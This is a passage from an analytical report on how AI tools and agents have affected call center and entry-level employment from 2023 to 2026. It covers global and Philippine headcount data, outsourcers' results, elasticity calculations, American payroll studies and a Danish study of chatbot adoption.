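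The hiring freezes may matter more than the layoffs. In a center where 30% of the workers leave each year, a complete freeze would shrink the staff by about 41% in 18 months, far more than the average cut of 16.7%. Since 45% of leaders reported a freeze but only 21% reported a reduction because of AI, many of the freezes must have been recent or partial, or the leaders attributed the resulting losses to something else. If the freezes last, more departments will shrink without dismissing anyone, and the people affected will be applicants who are not hired.

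## Call center jobs worldwide and offshore since 2023

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that the number of call center workers worldwide has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. The decline of about 2.2% a year is close to the average cut in Gartner's survey of service leaders. The Philippines, the largest offshore location, is still adding jobs. Employment can grow there while falling worldwide if companies move work to cheaper countries but need fewer workers overall.

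### The global decline

Revelio Labs compares headcount at the end of each quarter with headcount a year earlier. Of its 70 readings since 2009, only the latest eight show a fall, and the most recent fall was the steepest. Seventy quarters starting in March 2009 end in June 2026, so the falls must have begun around September 2024.

The decline started in rich countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to official figures in the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market* reports that American job postings for customer service are roughly 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings for all jobs are above theirs.

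In middle-income countries, call center employment used to grow in step with other office work. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, call center employment stalled or fell while other office jobs kept growing, so a general slump in office hiring can't explain the change. Something specific to call centers other than AI still could, since some companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been shrinking back to normal.

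The first falls in employment also came too early for AI agents to have caused much of the decline. In August 2024, Taobao's AI agent was finishing only about 2% of chats without human help. AI is a more plausible cause of the steeper falls of 2026, when the software was far better and many more companies used it.

Revelio Labs also followed people who left call centers in middle-income countries. Of those who changed jobs, 10.8% went into technical support, software and data, or customer success (helping business clients get value from a product). Median pay in these moves rose by 7% to 13%. Half of those who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The 10.8% is hard to interpret without the figure for earlier years, because such moves may always have been rare. It also leaves out people who found no new job.

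An International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio Labs found that the jobs most exposed to automation are a small share of employment in poorer countries, but are often the entry-level office jobs through which women and young people get steady work.

### Why the counts disagree

Other sources show growth. The association of Philippine contact centers reported that its sector's full-time workforce grew from 1.62 million in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025 (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). The analyst firm Cavell expects contact centers worldwide to employ 16.8 million people in 2029, up from 15.3 million in 2025 (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*).

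| Source | Workers counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call center workers worldwide | December 2023 to about June 2026 | −5.3% |
| Contact Center Pipeline | American customer service representatives in all industries | 2023 to the latest official count | −3.7% |
| Ayeng | Workers at Philippine contact center and business process companies | 2024 to 2025 | +4% |
| Sellers, citing Cavell | Contact center workers worldwide | 2025 to 2029 (forecast) | +10% |

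The Philippine association counts everyone who works at a type of company, while Revelio Labs counts a type of job. Those companies also do accounting, human resources work and content moderation for foreign clients, so growth in those services could hide a stall in phone and chat support.

The figures also come from different sources. Revelio Labs builds its estimates largely from public online profiles and adjusts them for people without one. Many low-paid support workers have no profile, and people who lose a job may not update theirs for months. The industry association gets its figures from its members and has a reason to reassure clients and recruits. Its president said that the 2025 figures counter the "common notion" that AI displaces workers. The Philippine count also stops in 2025, while the steepest fall in Revelio Labs' estimates came in 2026.

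Cavell's figure is a doubtful forecast. Cavell assumes that automation will prevent about 1.9 million jobs that companies would otherwise have created by 2029. Without automation, the total would reach 18.7 million, which requires growth of about 5% a year. Headcount has recently been falling by about 2% a year, so either automation is already cutting jobs far faster than Cavell assumed or growth without automation would be much weaker.

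Revelio Labs is the best source on the direction of global call center employment because it has used the same measure worldwide since 2009 and American figures agree with it. The size of the fall is less certain.

### The Philippines, India and Jamaica

The Philippine outsourcing industry grew from 1.3 million workers in 2019 to 1.82 million in 2024, or about 7% a year. Growth slowed to 3.7% in 2025, and the contact center association forecasts 2.6% for 2026. Contact center companies employ about 89% of these workers.

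In July 2026 the wider industry's association cut its targets for 2028. Its president, Jack Madrid, blamed AI adoption, changes in what clients buy, and competition from other countries. The table gives the old and new targets from Sellers' report, along with revenue per worker, calculated on the assumption that the low revenue figure belongs with the low job figure.

| | Revenue | Workers | Revenue per worker |
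|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | $40 billion | 1.9 million | $21,100 |
| 2028, original target | $59 billion | 2.5 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new best case | $50.5 billion | 2.14 million | $23,600 |
| 2028, new worst case | $43.3 billion | 1.85 million | $23,400 |

In the worst case, the industry would earn 8% more in 2028 than in 2025 with slightly fewer people. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) describes the same split between rising revenue and slowing job growth. By September, Madrid was saying the industry's strategy had moved from adding workers to building skills in AI and more valuable services (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026).

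However, revenue per worker is almost the same in the old and new targets. If the association had concluded that AI would let each person do much more, one would expect this figure to rise, unless clients claimed the whole gain through lower prices. The new targets look more like a smaller version of the old plan. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan similarly regards the cut partly as a correction of ambitious expectations. The original target would have required growth of 9.6% a year from 2025, while the new best case needs about 4%, close to what the industry had just achieved. He also warns that jobs can grow while AI displaces some workers, because hiring might have been stronger without it.

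The Philippines is more exposed to automation than most countries at its income level. A World Bank report quoted by Manila Bulletin (2025) found that more than 40% of Filipino workers do routine tasks that are vulnerable to automation.

Evidence on India is thinner and mostly concerns revenue. The outsourcer TP (2025), formerly Teleperformance, reported that demand for offshore work accelerated its Indian revenue growth during the first nine months of 2025. CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reported that automation had begun to replace tasks in both countries by June 2026. Neither source gives the number of Indian support workers, so it is unclear whether that number is growing.

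Jamaica is already losing outsourcing jobs. In July 2026, the industry association recalled its founding president for a plan to win back 10,000 of them (Sharma 2026, *QA*). Industry leaders told Hines (2026), in *BPO leaders bullish despite decline in employment numbers*, that Jamaica could return to annual earnings of $1 billion only by moving beyond traditional call center work and adopting AI. AI is not the only possible cause of the job losses, because in October 2025 a hurricane devastated western Jamaica, where much of the industry is based.

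### Results at TP and Concentrix

The two best-known outsourcers are having a poor year. In November 2026, TP cut its forecast and said it expected 2026 sales to fall, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, according to ABC Bourse's *Après un été délicat, TP anticipe désormais un recul de ses ventes* (2026). TP blamed worse conditions across the industry. The weakness was mainly outside customer support. ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026) reports 2% growth in the third quarter outside "trust and safety", which moderates what people post online.

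Concentrix, an American rival, reported revenue of $2.45 billion for its third fiscal quarter, down 1.2% from a year earlier. It expects $2.44 billion in the next quarter, about 3% less than analysts had predicted (StockStory's *CNXC Q3 Deep Dive* (2026)). It made an operating loss of about $900 million, a margin of −37.1%. Before interest, taxes, depreciation and one-off charges, however, it earned $363 million, so most of the loss must come from items such as a write-down of past acquisitions rather than from its day-to-day operations.

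A quarter earlier, Concentrix's managers had blamed weak results partly on clients moving work offshore faster, according to the financial site Barchart. Moving work offshore cuts an outsourcer's revenue even if the amount of work stays the same. Suppose a client pays $30 an hour for workers in the United States and could pay $12 in the Philippines. Moving 5% of its hours there would cut its bill by 3%. A 1.2% fall in Concentrix's revenue could therefore mean fewer support workers, or the same number in cheaper places.

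Both companies also face pressure as AI agents take over contacts they used to bill for. The chief executive of TaskUs, a smaller outsourcer, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. TP plans to save €150 million to €170 million a year through AI and other cost reductions.

### When higher productivity cuts jobs

An AI tool that raises output per worker makes each contact cheaper, and companies may then want more contacts. Whether jobs rise or fall depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%.

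Suppose output per worker rises by a fraction g, labor is a share s of total cost, and e is the elasticity. Suppose also that the tool is free and the whole saving goes into lower prices.

1. Each contact now needs 1/(1 + g) as much labor as before, so labor per contact falls by g/(1 + g).
2. The price of a contact falls by s × g/(1 + g), because only the labor part of the cost shrinks.
3. The number of contacts rises by e × s × g/(1 + g).
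4. The number of jobs is the new number of contacts divided by the new output per worker, so it changes from 1 to [1 + e × s × g/(1 + g)] ÷ (1 + g).

Jobs stay the same only if contacts rise by exactly g. Setting e × s × g/(1 + g) equal to g and solving for e gives:

e = (1 + g)/s

Jobs fall if the price elasticity of demand for contacts is below 1.64, given the 15% productivity gain from the first large AI assistant and the 70% labor share typical of rich countries (1.15 ÷ 0.7 = 1.64). At an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls by 9.1%, contacts rise by 4.6%, and jobs fall by about 9% (1.046 ÷ 1.15 = 0.91).

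The table also includes T-Tech, where the saving was larger. Software there cut workers' time per customer by 39%, which is equivalent to a 64% increase in output per worker.

| Elasticity of demand | Jobs after a 15% gain in output per worker | Jobs after a 64% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13% | −39% |
| 0.5 | −9% | −31% |
| 1 | −5% | −22% |
| 2 | +3% | −6% |
| Break-even elasticity | 1.64 | 2.34 |

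The formula measures both percentage changes from the starting point. On the constant-elasticity curve that economists often use instead, the break-even point for a 15% gain is 1.46, and the job loss at an elasticity of 0.5 is still about 9%. Where wages are low, labor is a smaller part of the cost, so the break-even point is higher. With a labor share of one half, it is 2.3 under the formula.

Assuming that companies pass on all the savings makes the jobs estimate more optimistic. If the outsourcer or the AI vendor keeps the savings, the price does not fall, demand does not rise, and a 15% productivity gain cuts 13% of jobs.

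### Why cheaper support creates little extra demand

An elasticity above 1.64 is high for any product, and customers pay for support only indirectly, through the price of something else, such as a phone plan. If support makes up 3% of a phone company's costs, a 9.1% cut in the price of support lowers the cost of the plan by 0.27%. If the company passes on that saving and every 1% off the price of the plan brings in 2% more customers, customers and contacts rise by about 0.55%. The elasticity of demand for support through this channel is then only 0.06.

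Companies may also offer more support when it costs less, for example by opening at night or making the phone number easier to find. Many currently ration support through long waits, so this effect could be much larger. But software handles much of the extra demand, and those contacts don't add jobs.

The essay *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?* makes an extreme version of the argument, that there is a "lump of calls to answer". Economists usually reject the idea that an economy has a fixed amount of work to do, but the essay claims only that the number of calls is fixed. That is probably close to true when the price of support falls.

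But demand grows for other reasons, as people open more accounts and order more parcels. The number of American customer service representatives grew for two decades even though phone menus took over a large share of calls. If contacts grew by 3% a year, the industry would recover from a 9% loss of jobs in a little over three years. Recovering from a 31% loss would take about 12 years, assuming AI did not improve in the meantime.

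### Gains in one country, losses worldwide

Demand for one country's support workers responds much more strongly to price than demand for support as a whole, because companies can move work between countries. Suppose the world has 100 support workers, 60 in rich countries and 40 offshore. AI raises output per worker by 15%, demand rises by 4.6%, and the total number of workers falls to 91. If the offshore share of the work rises from 40% to 46% at the same time, the offshore countries have 42 workers, 5% more than before, and the rich countries have 49, 18% fewer.

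The real figures fit this pattern. The Philippine contact center sector has about 11% of the 15.3 million workers in Cavell's count. If it grew by 4% in a year when the world total fell by 2.2%, employment in the rest of the world must have fallen by about 3%. This calculation is rough because it combines three sources with different definitions, but it shows that the Philippine and global figures don't contradict each other.

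Labor costs can explain why rich countries lost jobs first. If an agent spends 6 minutes on each contact and is occupied 80% of the time, each contact takes 7.5 minutes of paid time. That costs about $2.24 in wages for an American who earns $17.90 an hour and about $0.55 for a Filipino who earns $4.40. Software that resolves the contact for $1 would cost less than the American's wages but more than the Filipino's, before counting other costs such as offices and managers.

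The order in which jobs disappear therefore depends on what AI agents cost, and estimates vary widely. "Where Will Call Center Workers Go?" puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 for a person and "pennies" for AI. Gartner predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved problem, which is more than many offshore workers cost. The first estimate covers a single call, even if it doesn't resolve the problem, while Gartner's may include several attempts and a lot of supporting software. Neither is a safe basis for a forecast. Low wages would protect offshore jobs for years if Gartner is right, but not if AI costs pennies.

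### AI that improves workers' English

Another possible reason for the shift is that AI makes offshore workers easier for foreign customers to understand. The software company's assistant made Filipino workers' messages read more like those of native speakers, and TP has introduced software that softens Indian workers' accents as they talk. If language barriers helped keep support work in rich countries, such tools should lead companies to move more of it abroad.

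Some evidence is consistent with AI moving call center work offshore. Concentrix's clients have moved work offshore faster, and TP's Indian business grew faster in 2025. Better language tools should also help countries whose workers speak less fluent English, at the expense of those whose workers speak it best. Job losses in English-speaking Jamaica are consistent with this.

Each of these facts has another explanation. Clients under pressure to cut costs move work to cheaper countries with or without new software, as they did for two decades before 2020. A hurricane hit Jamaica. The Philippines should benefit from any general rise in offshoring, but its call center growth has slowed by about half since these tools arrived. Most of the software company's workers already wrote clear English in chat before they had the assistant.

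A convincing test would compare offices of the same outsourcer that received the tools at different times and measure how much work clients sent to each. Until someone runs such a test, the claim is plausible for voice calls, where accents cause more trouble, and weak for chat. The advantage may not last, because software that can rewrite a worker's English can also write the reply.

### The "Jevons" reading of Philippine growth

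Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the Philippine figures. "This is Jevons paradox in action", he wrote, as quoted by Rogelberg. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because people found many new uses for the cheaper power. Slok argues that AI has made call center work cheaper, so companies are buying more of it.

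Here companies are using labor more efficiently, so a true Jevons effect would require AI to increase the total hours of support work. With a 15% gain in output per worker, 4% more jobs would require about 20% more contacts. For a 9.1% price cut to cause that increase, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 2.1, far higher than is likely for support.

The timing doesn't fit a Jevons effect either. Slok's figures show growth in every year from 2016, long before companies used generative AI, and growth has slowed since they began to. A Jevons effect should also raise the world total, which is falling. The Philippines' rising share of that shrinking total is enough to explain its gains. This also fits the contact center association's survey, in which companies ranked larger orders from existing clients and the addition of new clients as the main reasons for growth, ahead of AI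 and other new technology.

Slok also points to unemployment, which fell in the Philippines from 9% in 2021 to about 5% in July 2026, and in India from around 7% to 6%. But 2021 was a pandemic year, and national unemployment is a poor measure of contact center job losses. The Philippine labor force is about 50 million, so if the contact center sector lost 5.3% of its workers and none of them found another job, unemployment would rise by less than 0.2 percentage points. The effect would be smaller in India.

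### American bills and rules on offshoring

The United States may restrict offshore support work for reasons that have little to do with AI. The bipartisan Keep Call Centers in America bill, introduced in the Senate in July 2025, would require companies to notify the government before moving a call center abroad, and would bar companies that move one from new federal grants and loans. Callers would learn where the worker is and whether they are talking to AI, and could ask for someone in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission has also proposed rules to bring call centers back, which would presumably apply only to the companies it regulates, such as phone and cable providers.

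Neither had taken effect when The Straits Times discussed them in November 2026. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. In June, companies in the Philippines and India were already preparing to oppose the American plans, according to The Star's *US plans to curb the call centre industry* (2026).

The proposals could affect jobs before they become law. Punongbayan thinks clients may postpone expanding in the Philippines while they wait for the outcome, and that researchers should study this effect separately from automation. If Philippine hiring slows in 2027, observers could easily attribute the slowdown to AI even if the proposals in Washington caused part of it.

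If the rules pass, they may bring fewer jobs back to the United States than their supporters hope. A Filipino worker costs $0.55 in wages per contact, which is hard for software to undercut, while an American costs $2.24, which is much easier. A company that can no longer send its calls to Manila may well give more of them to an AI agent. The bill would limit this by giving callers the right to ask for a person in the United States, but only for callers who use it.

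## Who is no longer hired: payroll evidence from the US and Denmark, 2022–2026

An American company that gives more of its calls to an AI agent can reduce its staff without dismissing anyone by not replacing the people who leave. Layoff counts miss this decline, but payroll records capture it because they list everyone a company pays each month. American payroll records show that since late 2022, employment has fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, but not among older workers. Economists in Denmark found a similar decline among young workers, but it did not come from the companies that had adopted AI.

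### How a team shrinks without layoffs

If a center with 200 workers and 60% annual turnover, the high-end industry estimate, stopped hiring, 80 of those workers would remain after a year. If people leave at a steady rate, the share remaining after t years is 0.4^t, so the team would halve in ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.4 = 0.76 years, or about nine months.

| Months since the freeze began | 60% turnover, nobody replaced | 60% turnover, half of leavers replaced | 30% turnover, nobody replaced |
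|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 159 | 178 | 183 |
| 6 | 126 | 159 | 167 |
| 9 | 101 | 142 | 153 |
| 12 | 80 | 126 | 140 |
| 18 | 51 | 101 | 117 |

The nine months are correct if "60% turnover" means that 60 of every 100 people on the payroll in January have gone a year later. Many companies instead divide the year's departures by the average headcount, so a job that three people leave in one year counts three times. By that definition, 60% turnover means about 5% of the current staff leave each month, and a team that hires nobody takes 13 to 14 months to halve. It would take longer still if newcomers leave more often than veterans, because the team would soon have few newcomers.

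A hiring freeze also makes a team older. Even if nobody quits, about a quarter of the workers aged 22 to 25 turn 26 each year, and only hiring can replace them. Older age groups gain people from the group below, so a company that cuts hiring equally at all ages will see its youngest group shrink first. Nearly half of the service leaders in Gartner's survey reported a freeze, so one would expect payrolls to show a decline among young support workers first.

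### What American payrolls show

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for such a pattern in records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the study of the software company's assistant. The ADP records cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, at companies that used ADP continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. The economists sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models, using ratings made with GPT-4. Customer service representatives are in the most exposed group.

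Between November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation with data up to July 2025 gave 15%.

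News reports often cite two older figures from the same project, 13% and 16%, the second from the November 2025 version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025). Both came from a regression that adjusted for changes at each company, so they cannot be compared directly with the 19%. Measured consistently, the gap grew by four percentage points in eleven months.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, while employment in the most exposed group grew by 4%. Young workers are too few to move these totals much. They made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Their shortfall therefore equals just under 1% of all jobs in the sample.

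The 19% is an average across many occupations. For customer service representatives specifically, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab publishes a monthly chart of employment by age. In the October 2026 update, employment had fallen noticeably since ChatGPT's launch among workers aged 22–25 and 26–30, and had grown in every older group. The pattern is much the same for software developers. Among stock clerks, whose work is far less exposed to AI, employment trends differ little by age. Among home health aides, employment has grown most for the youngest workers.

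The decline comes from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues divided each year's new hires, and each year's departures, by the headcount a year earlier. Since 2022, a gap in hiring rates has opened between young workers in the most and least exposed occupations. Departure rates have fallen in both groups, at least as much in the most exposed, whereas they should have risen if companies were replacing young employees with software.

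Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs. But payroll records for an occupation cover only the people hired into it. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, instead follows new college graduates. Among those with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they shifted to lower-paying sectors. Pay in an occupation can therefore hold steady while people who would once have entered it earn less elsewhere.

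### Reasons to doubt that AI is the cause

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI. To test other explanations, they compared the most and least exposed occupations after adjusting for other differences between them. The table gives the difference in employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 at companies with records since 2018.

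| Adjustment | Most exposed compared with least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| How much of the work people do from home | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

Adjusting for education halves the gap. If AI does best at knowledge that people acquire in formal education, this adjustment hides part of AI's effect on jobs. But if the pandemic disrupted young graduates' education, or demand for graduates fell for reasons unrelated to AI, the smaller, adjusted gap is closer to the truth.

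The education objection probably matters less for support work, which typically requires only a high school diploma, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. The same gap appears there among workers up to age 30, so experience may protect support workers less than it protects graduates.

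Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, and young workers' employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. It was back at that level by late 2022, so a simple return to normal should have ended then.

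The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed young workers was 2 points in the American Community Survey, which is within the margin of error, compared with 13 points in the ADP sample. The gaps in the two sources are similar for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, and differ most for education, health care and public administration. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may explain some of the discrepancy.

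For support work, the most serious weakness may be that the sample follows a fixed set of companies. If one of them closes its contact center and hires an outsourcer, its young support workers disappear from the data, even if the outsourcer hires as many people in another state or in Manila. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that jobs may have moved to companies outside the sample. They find a similar pattern in occupations that people can't do remotely, so outsourcing is unlikely to explain the whole result, but it could explain part of the decline in support jobs.

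### Official counts and projections

National government figures show a larger problem than the payroll sample does. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the largest job declines* counts 2,666,000 customer service representatives in 2025 and projects 2,524,100 in 2035. Only cashiers and office clerks are expected to lose more jobs. The Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% over the same decade.

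In an earlier forecast, the Bureau counted 2,982,900 customer service representatives in 2022 and expected 162,700 fewer by 2032. By 2025, the count had already fallen by 316,900, nearly twice the drop predicted for the full ten years. The Bureau revises its data and methods between editions, so part of this drop may not be real. The official series that Contact Center Pipeline cites shows a fall of only 3.7% since 2023.

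Both series are falling faster than the new projection of a 5% loss over ten years, or about 0.5% a year. For that to be right, employment would have to decline more slowly from now on, even as AI agents improve quickly. The projected loss therefore looks too small.

The occupation's national decline also makes the payroll chart less reassuring for older support workers. ADP's sample contains only companies that survived, and its total employment has grown about twice as fast as the country's since 2022. Older support workers may be gaining jobs at these companies while losing them at companies outside the sample.

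### The Danish study

ADP's records don't identify which companies use AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) connected AI use to jobs and pay in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Working with the national statistics office, they surveyed workers in 11 occupations where they expected chatbots to have the earliest and strongest effects, including customer support, software development, accounting and teaching. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces answered. The economists linked each person's answers to government records of monthly earnings, hours and occupation.

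"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" uses difference-in-differences to compare Danish workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Earnings and recorded hours did not differ, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction by December 2024. The result held for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported large productivity gains. There was no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations studied, including customer support.

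Chatbots did change how people worked. Where employers encouraged their use, supplied a company chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had used one on the job, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day. About 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. Some took on new work, such as checking what the software had written. This could explain why hours did not fall, as employers may have got more work from the same staff without yet making cuts.

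Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment had fallen in exposed Danish occupations, as it had in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers more than workplaces that didn't, and the two groups did not differ in hiring, departures or wage bills.

### How both findings can be true

The American economists compare occupations, while the Danish economists compare employers within an occupation. Suppose young people's employment rises by 10% in a less exposed occupation and falls by 11% in an exposed one, with the same fall at companies that use AI and companies that don't. Comparing the occupations gives a 19% shortfall in the exposed one, while comparing the companies shows no effect. Both results are correct, and together they imply that something reduced hiring throughout the exposed occupation.

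That common cause may have nothing to do with AI. Interest rates, the end of pandemic hiring and the shift to remote work all affected companies with and without chatbots. This is the simplest interpretation of the Danish result, which is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the decline up to 2024.

AI could also affect companies that have not adopted it. Managers who expect software to take over entry-level work may stop hiring before they buy any, as Uber cut staff in 2026 before reorganizing for wider use of AI. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research summary by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that human resources executives see the effects of AI more in hiring they avoid than in layoffs. The Danish comparison would miss this effect on non-adopters because they and adopters would both hire less.

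The Danish comparison may also be less clear because workers in the comparison group used chatbots too. Even in workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one on the job. Daily use differed more, at 7% in these workplaces and 28% where employers did the most to promote them.

Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers about whether they used chatbots and whether their employers encouraged it, so their results concern AI assistants. A company with an AI agent answering customers on its website but no chatbot for its staff would count as a nonadopter. The study therefore provides little evidence about the technology most likely to replace support workers.

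The Danish records end in December 2024, when AI agents were rare and weak. The gap among young Americans grew from 15% to 19% after that date. The Danish result is good evidence about chatbots in 2023 and 2024, but it can't rule out an effect from the much stronger software of 2026.

### Why companies hire fewer of the people AI helped most

Young people are the ones American companies have stopped hiring, even though a tool like the software company's assistant would seem to give companies more reason to hire beginners. That assistant raised the output of new and weaker workers by about 30%.

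Part of the conflict comes from comparing different people. The payroll data group workers by age, while the assistant study grouped them by months in the job, so a 25-year-old could count as experienced in that study and a 45-year-old as a beginner. Most of the study's workers were in the Philippines, and companies with such tools may be hiring more beginners there and fewer young Americans, though nobody has tested this.

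The remaining conflict has several possible explanations, and more than one may be right.

### Fewer beginners for the same work

If the number of contacts is fixed, a tool that makes beginners more productive reduces the number of beginners a company needs. Suppose a center has to solve 100 problems an hour. Its 20 veterans solve 2.5 each, or 50 in total. Beginners solve 1.5 each, so the center needs about 33 of them to solve the other 50. If an assistant raises beginners' output by 30%, to 1.95, the center needs only about 26. The veterans' output and jobs are unchanged, so all the job losses fall on beginners, even though they are the ones the tool made more productive.

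The American gap has widened for more than three years, although the drop in hiring should be temporary. The assistant makes beginners better value, so as veterans leave, a company that watches its costs should replace more of them with beginners.

The evidence that assistants saved this much labor is also weak. The example uses the gain at one company. Taobao's assistant shortened chats by only about 1%, and Danish workers with chatbots worked as many hours as before. Assistants have probably reduced the need for beginners at some companies, but by 2024 the effect was too small to explain most of the decline.

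### AI agents and simple contacts

An AI agent competes with beginners more directly than an AI assistant does. It handles the simplest contacts, which many centers give to new staff because those contacts require little training. The harder contacts that remain are better suited to people who know the products and can calm an angry customer. Beginners with an assistant might manage some of these too, but the company needs fewer workers in total and already employs experienced ones.

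Brynjolfsson and colleagues have some evidence for this explanation. They used Anthropic's data on conversations with its language model, Claude, to separate occupations where people mostly hand over whole tasks from those where they mostly work alongside the software. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment was about 10% lower for each standard deviation increase in people's tendency to hand over tasks in an occupation. This difference shrank steadily with age. Employment was slightly higher for workers over 40 in occupations where people worked alongside the software more. Customer service is among the occupations where people hand over the most tasks.

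However, these data describe what people ask Claude to do, not what AI agents do in contact centers. A comparison of states is also suggestive. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 19% in the states that use Claude most and fell least in the states that have been slow to adopt it. But states that adopt AI early tend to differ in other ways, including how much technology work they have.

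AI agents are a plausible cause of the widening decline since 2024, but the timing does not fit the earlier losses. Young people's employment began to fall in 2022 and 2023, when language models were too weak to answer customers on their own. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues added their broadest set of controls in early 2026, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab concludes that other factors probably caused the earlier losses.

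The economists theorize that AI replaces codified knowledge, which beginners bring from school, and complements the tacit knowledge that comes with experience. This fits poorly with the findings at the software company, where the assistant seems to have given beginners some of the best workers' tacit knowledge. The link between codified knowledge and falling employment also disappears once the economists adjust for education, so the theory needs better evidence.

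### A weak labor market

When companies hire less, young people suffer most because they are looking for a first job. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. SIEPR cites two papers that found hiring in AI-exposed occupations began to fall between those two events. Many companies had also overhired during the pandemic, and remote work makes it harder for beginners to learn from colleagues.

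Unemployment figures support the same conclusion. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed. But these figures group unemployed people by their last job, so they leave out people who have never had a job.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) includes such people because it covers recent graduates whatever jobs they had held. Their unemployment did not jump in the summer of 2026, nor did it rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment where remote work was more common. A graduate who wanted an office job but works in a shop counts as employed, so this result does not rule out the fall in pay that the Census Bureau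 paper found.

The main argument against blaming the weak labor market is that it should also have hurt young workers in less exposed jobs, but their employment grew by 10%. Interest rates also stopped rising in 2023 and later fell, while the gap kept widening. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates did not change the gap, though the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and may fit office work badly.

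A recovery in hiring would be a better test, because a gap caused by a weak market should then narrow. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, saw growing evidence in September that the American recovery was regaining momentum after a pause of a few months. The decline among young workers in exposed occupations was still deepening in the October update of the Stanford charts. A few months of data can't settle the question, but so far a stronger labor market has not brought these jobs back.

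## Which findings held in other occupations, 2023–2026

Most experiments with writers, consultants and programmers found that AI speeds up short, self-contained tasks, as it did in contact centers. Weaker workers often gained the most, but not always. Studies of employment use American payroll records, which cover customer service and other exposed occupations, and payment records, which show which companies bought AI and how their staffing changed. These studies disagree about whether AI increases or reduces employment.

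### Speed in writing, consulting and programming

In a 2023 experiment, the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. At that speed, they would finish 67% more pieces an hour (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67), more than four times the 15% gain at the software company. But the tasks took less than half an hour and required no knowledge of a particular company's products, and no one had to use the results.

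Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On 18 typical consulting tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and received quality scores more than 40% higher than those without it. On a business problem that the researchers had designed to be beyond GPT-4, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

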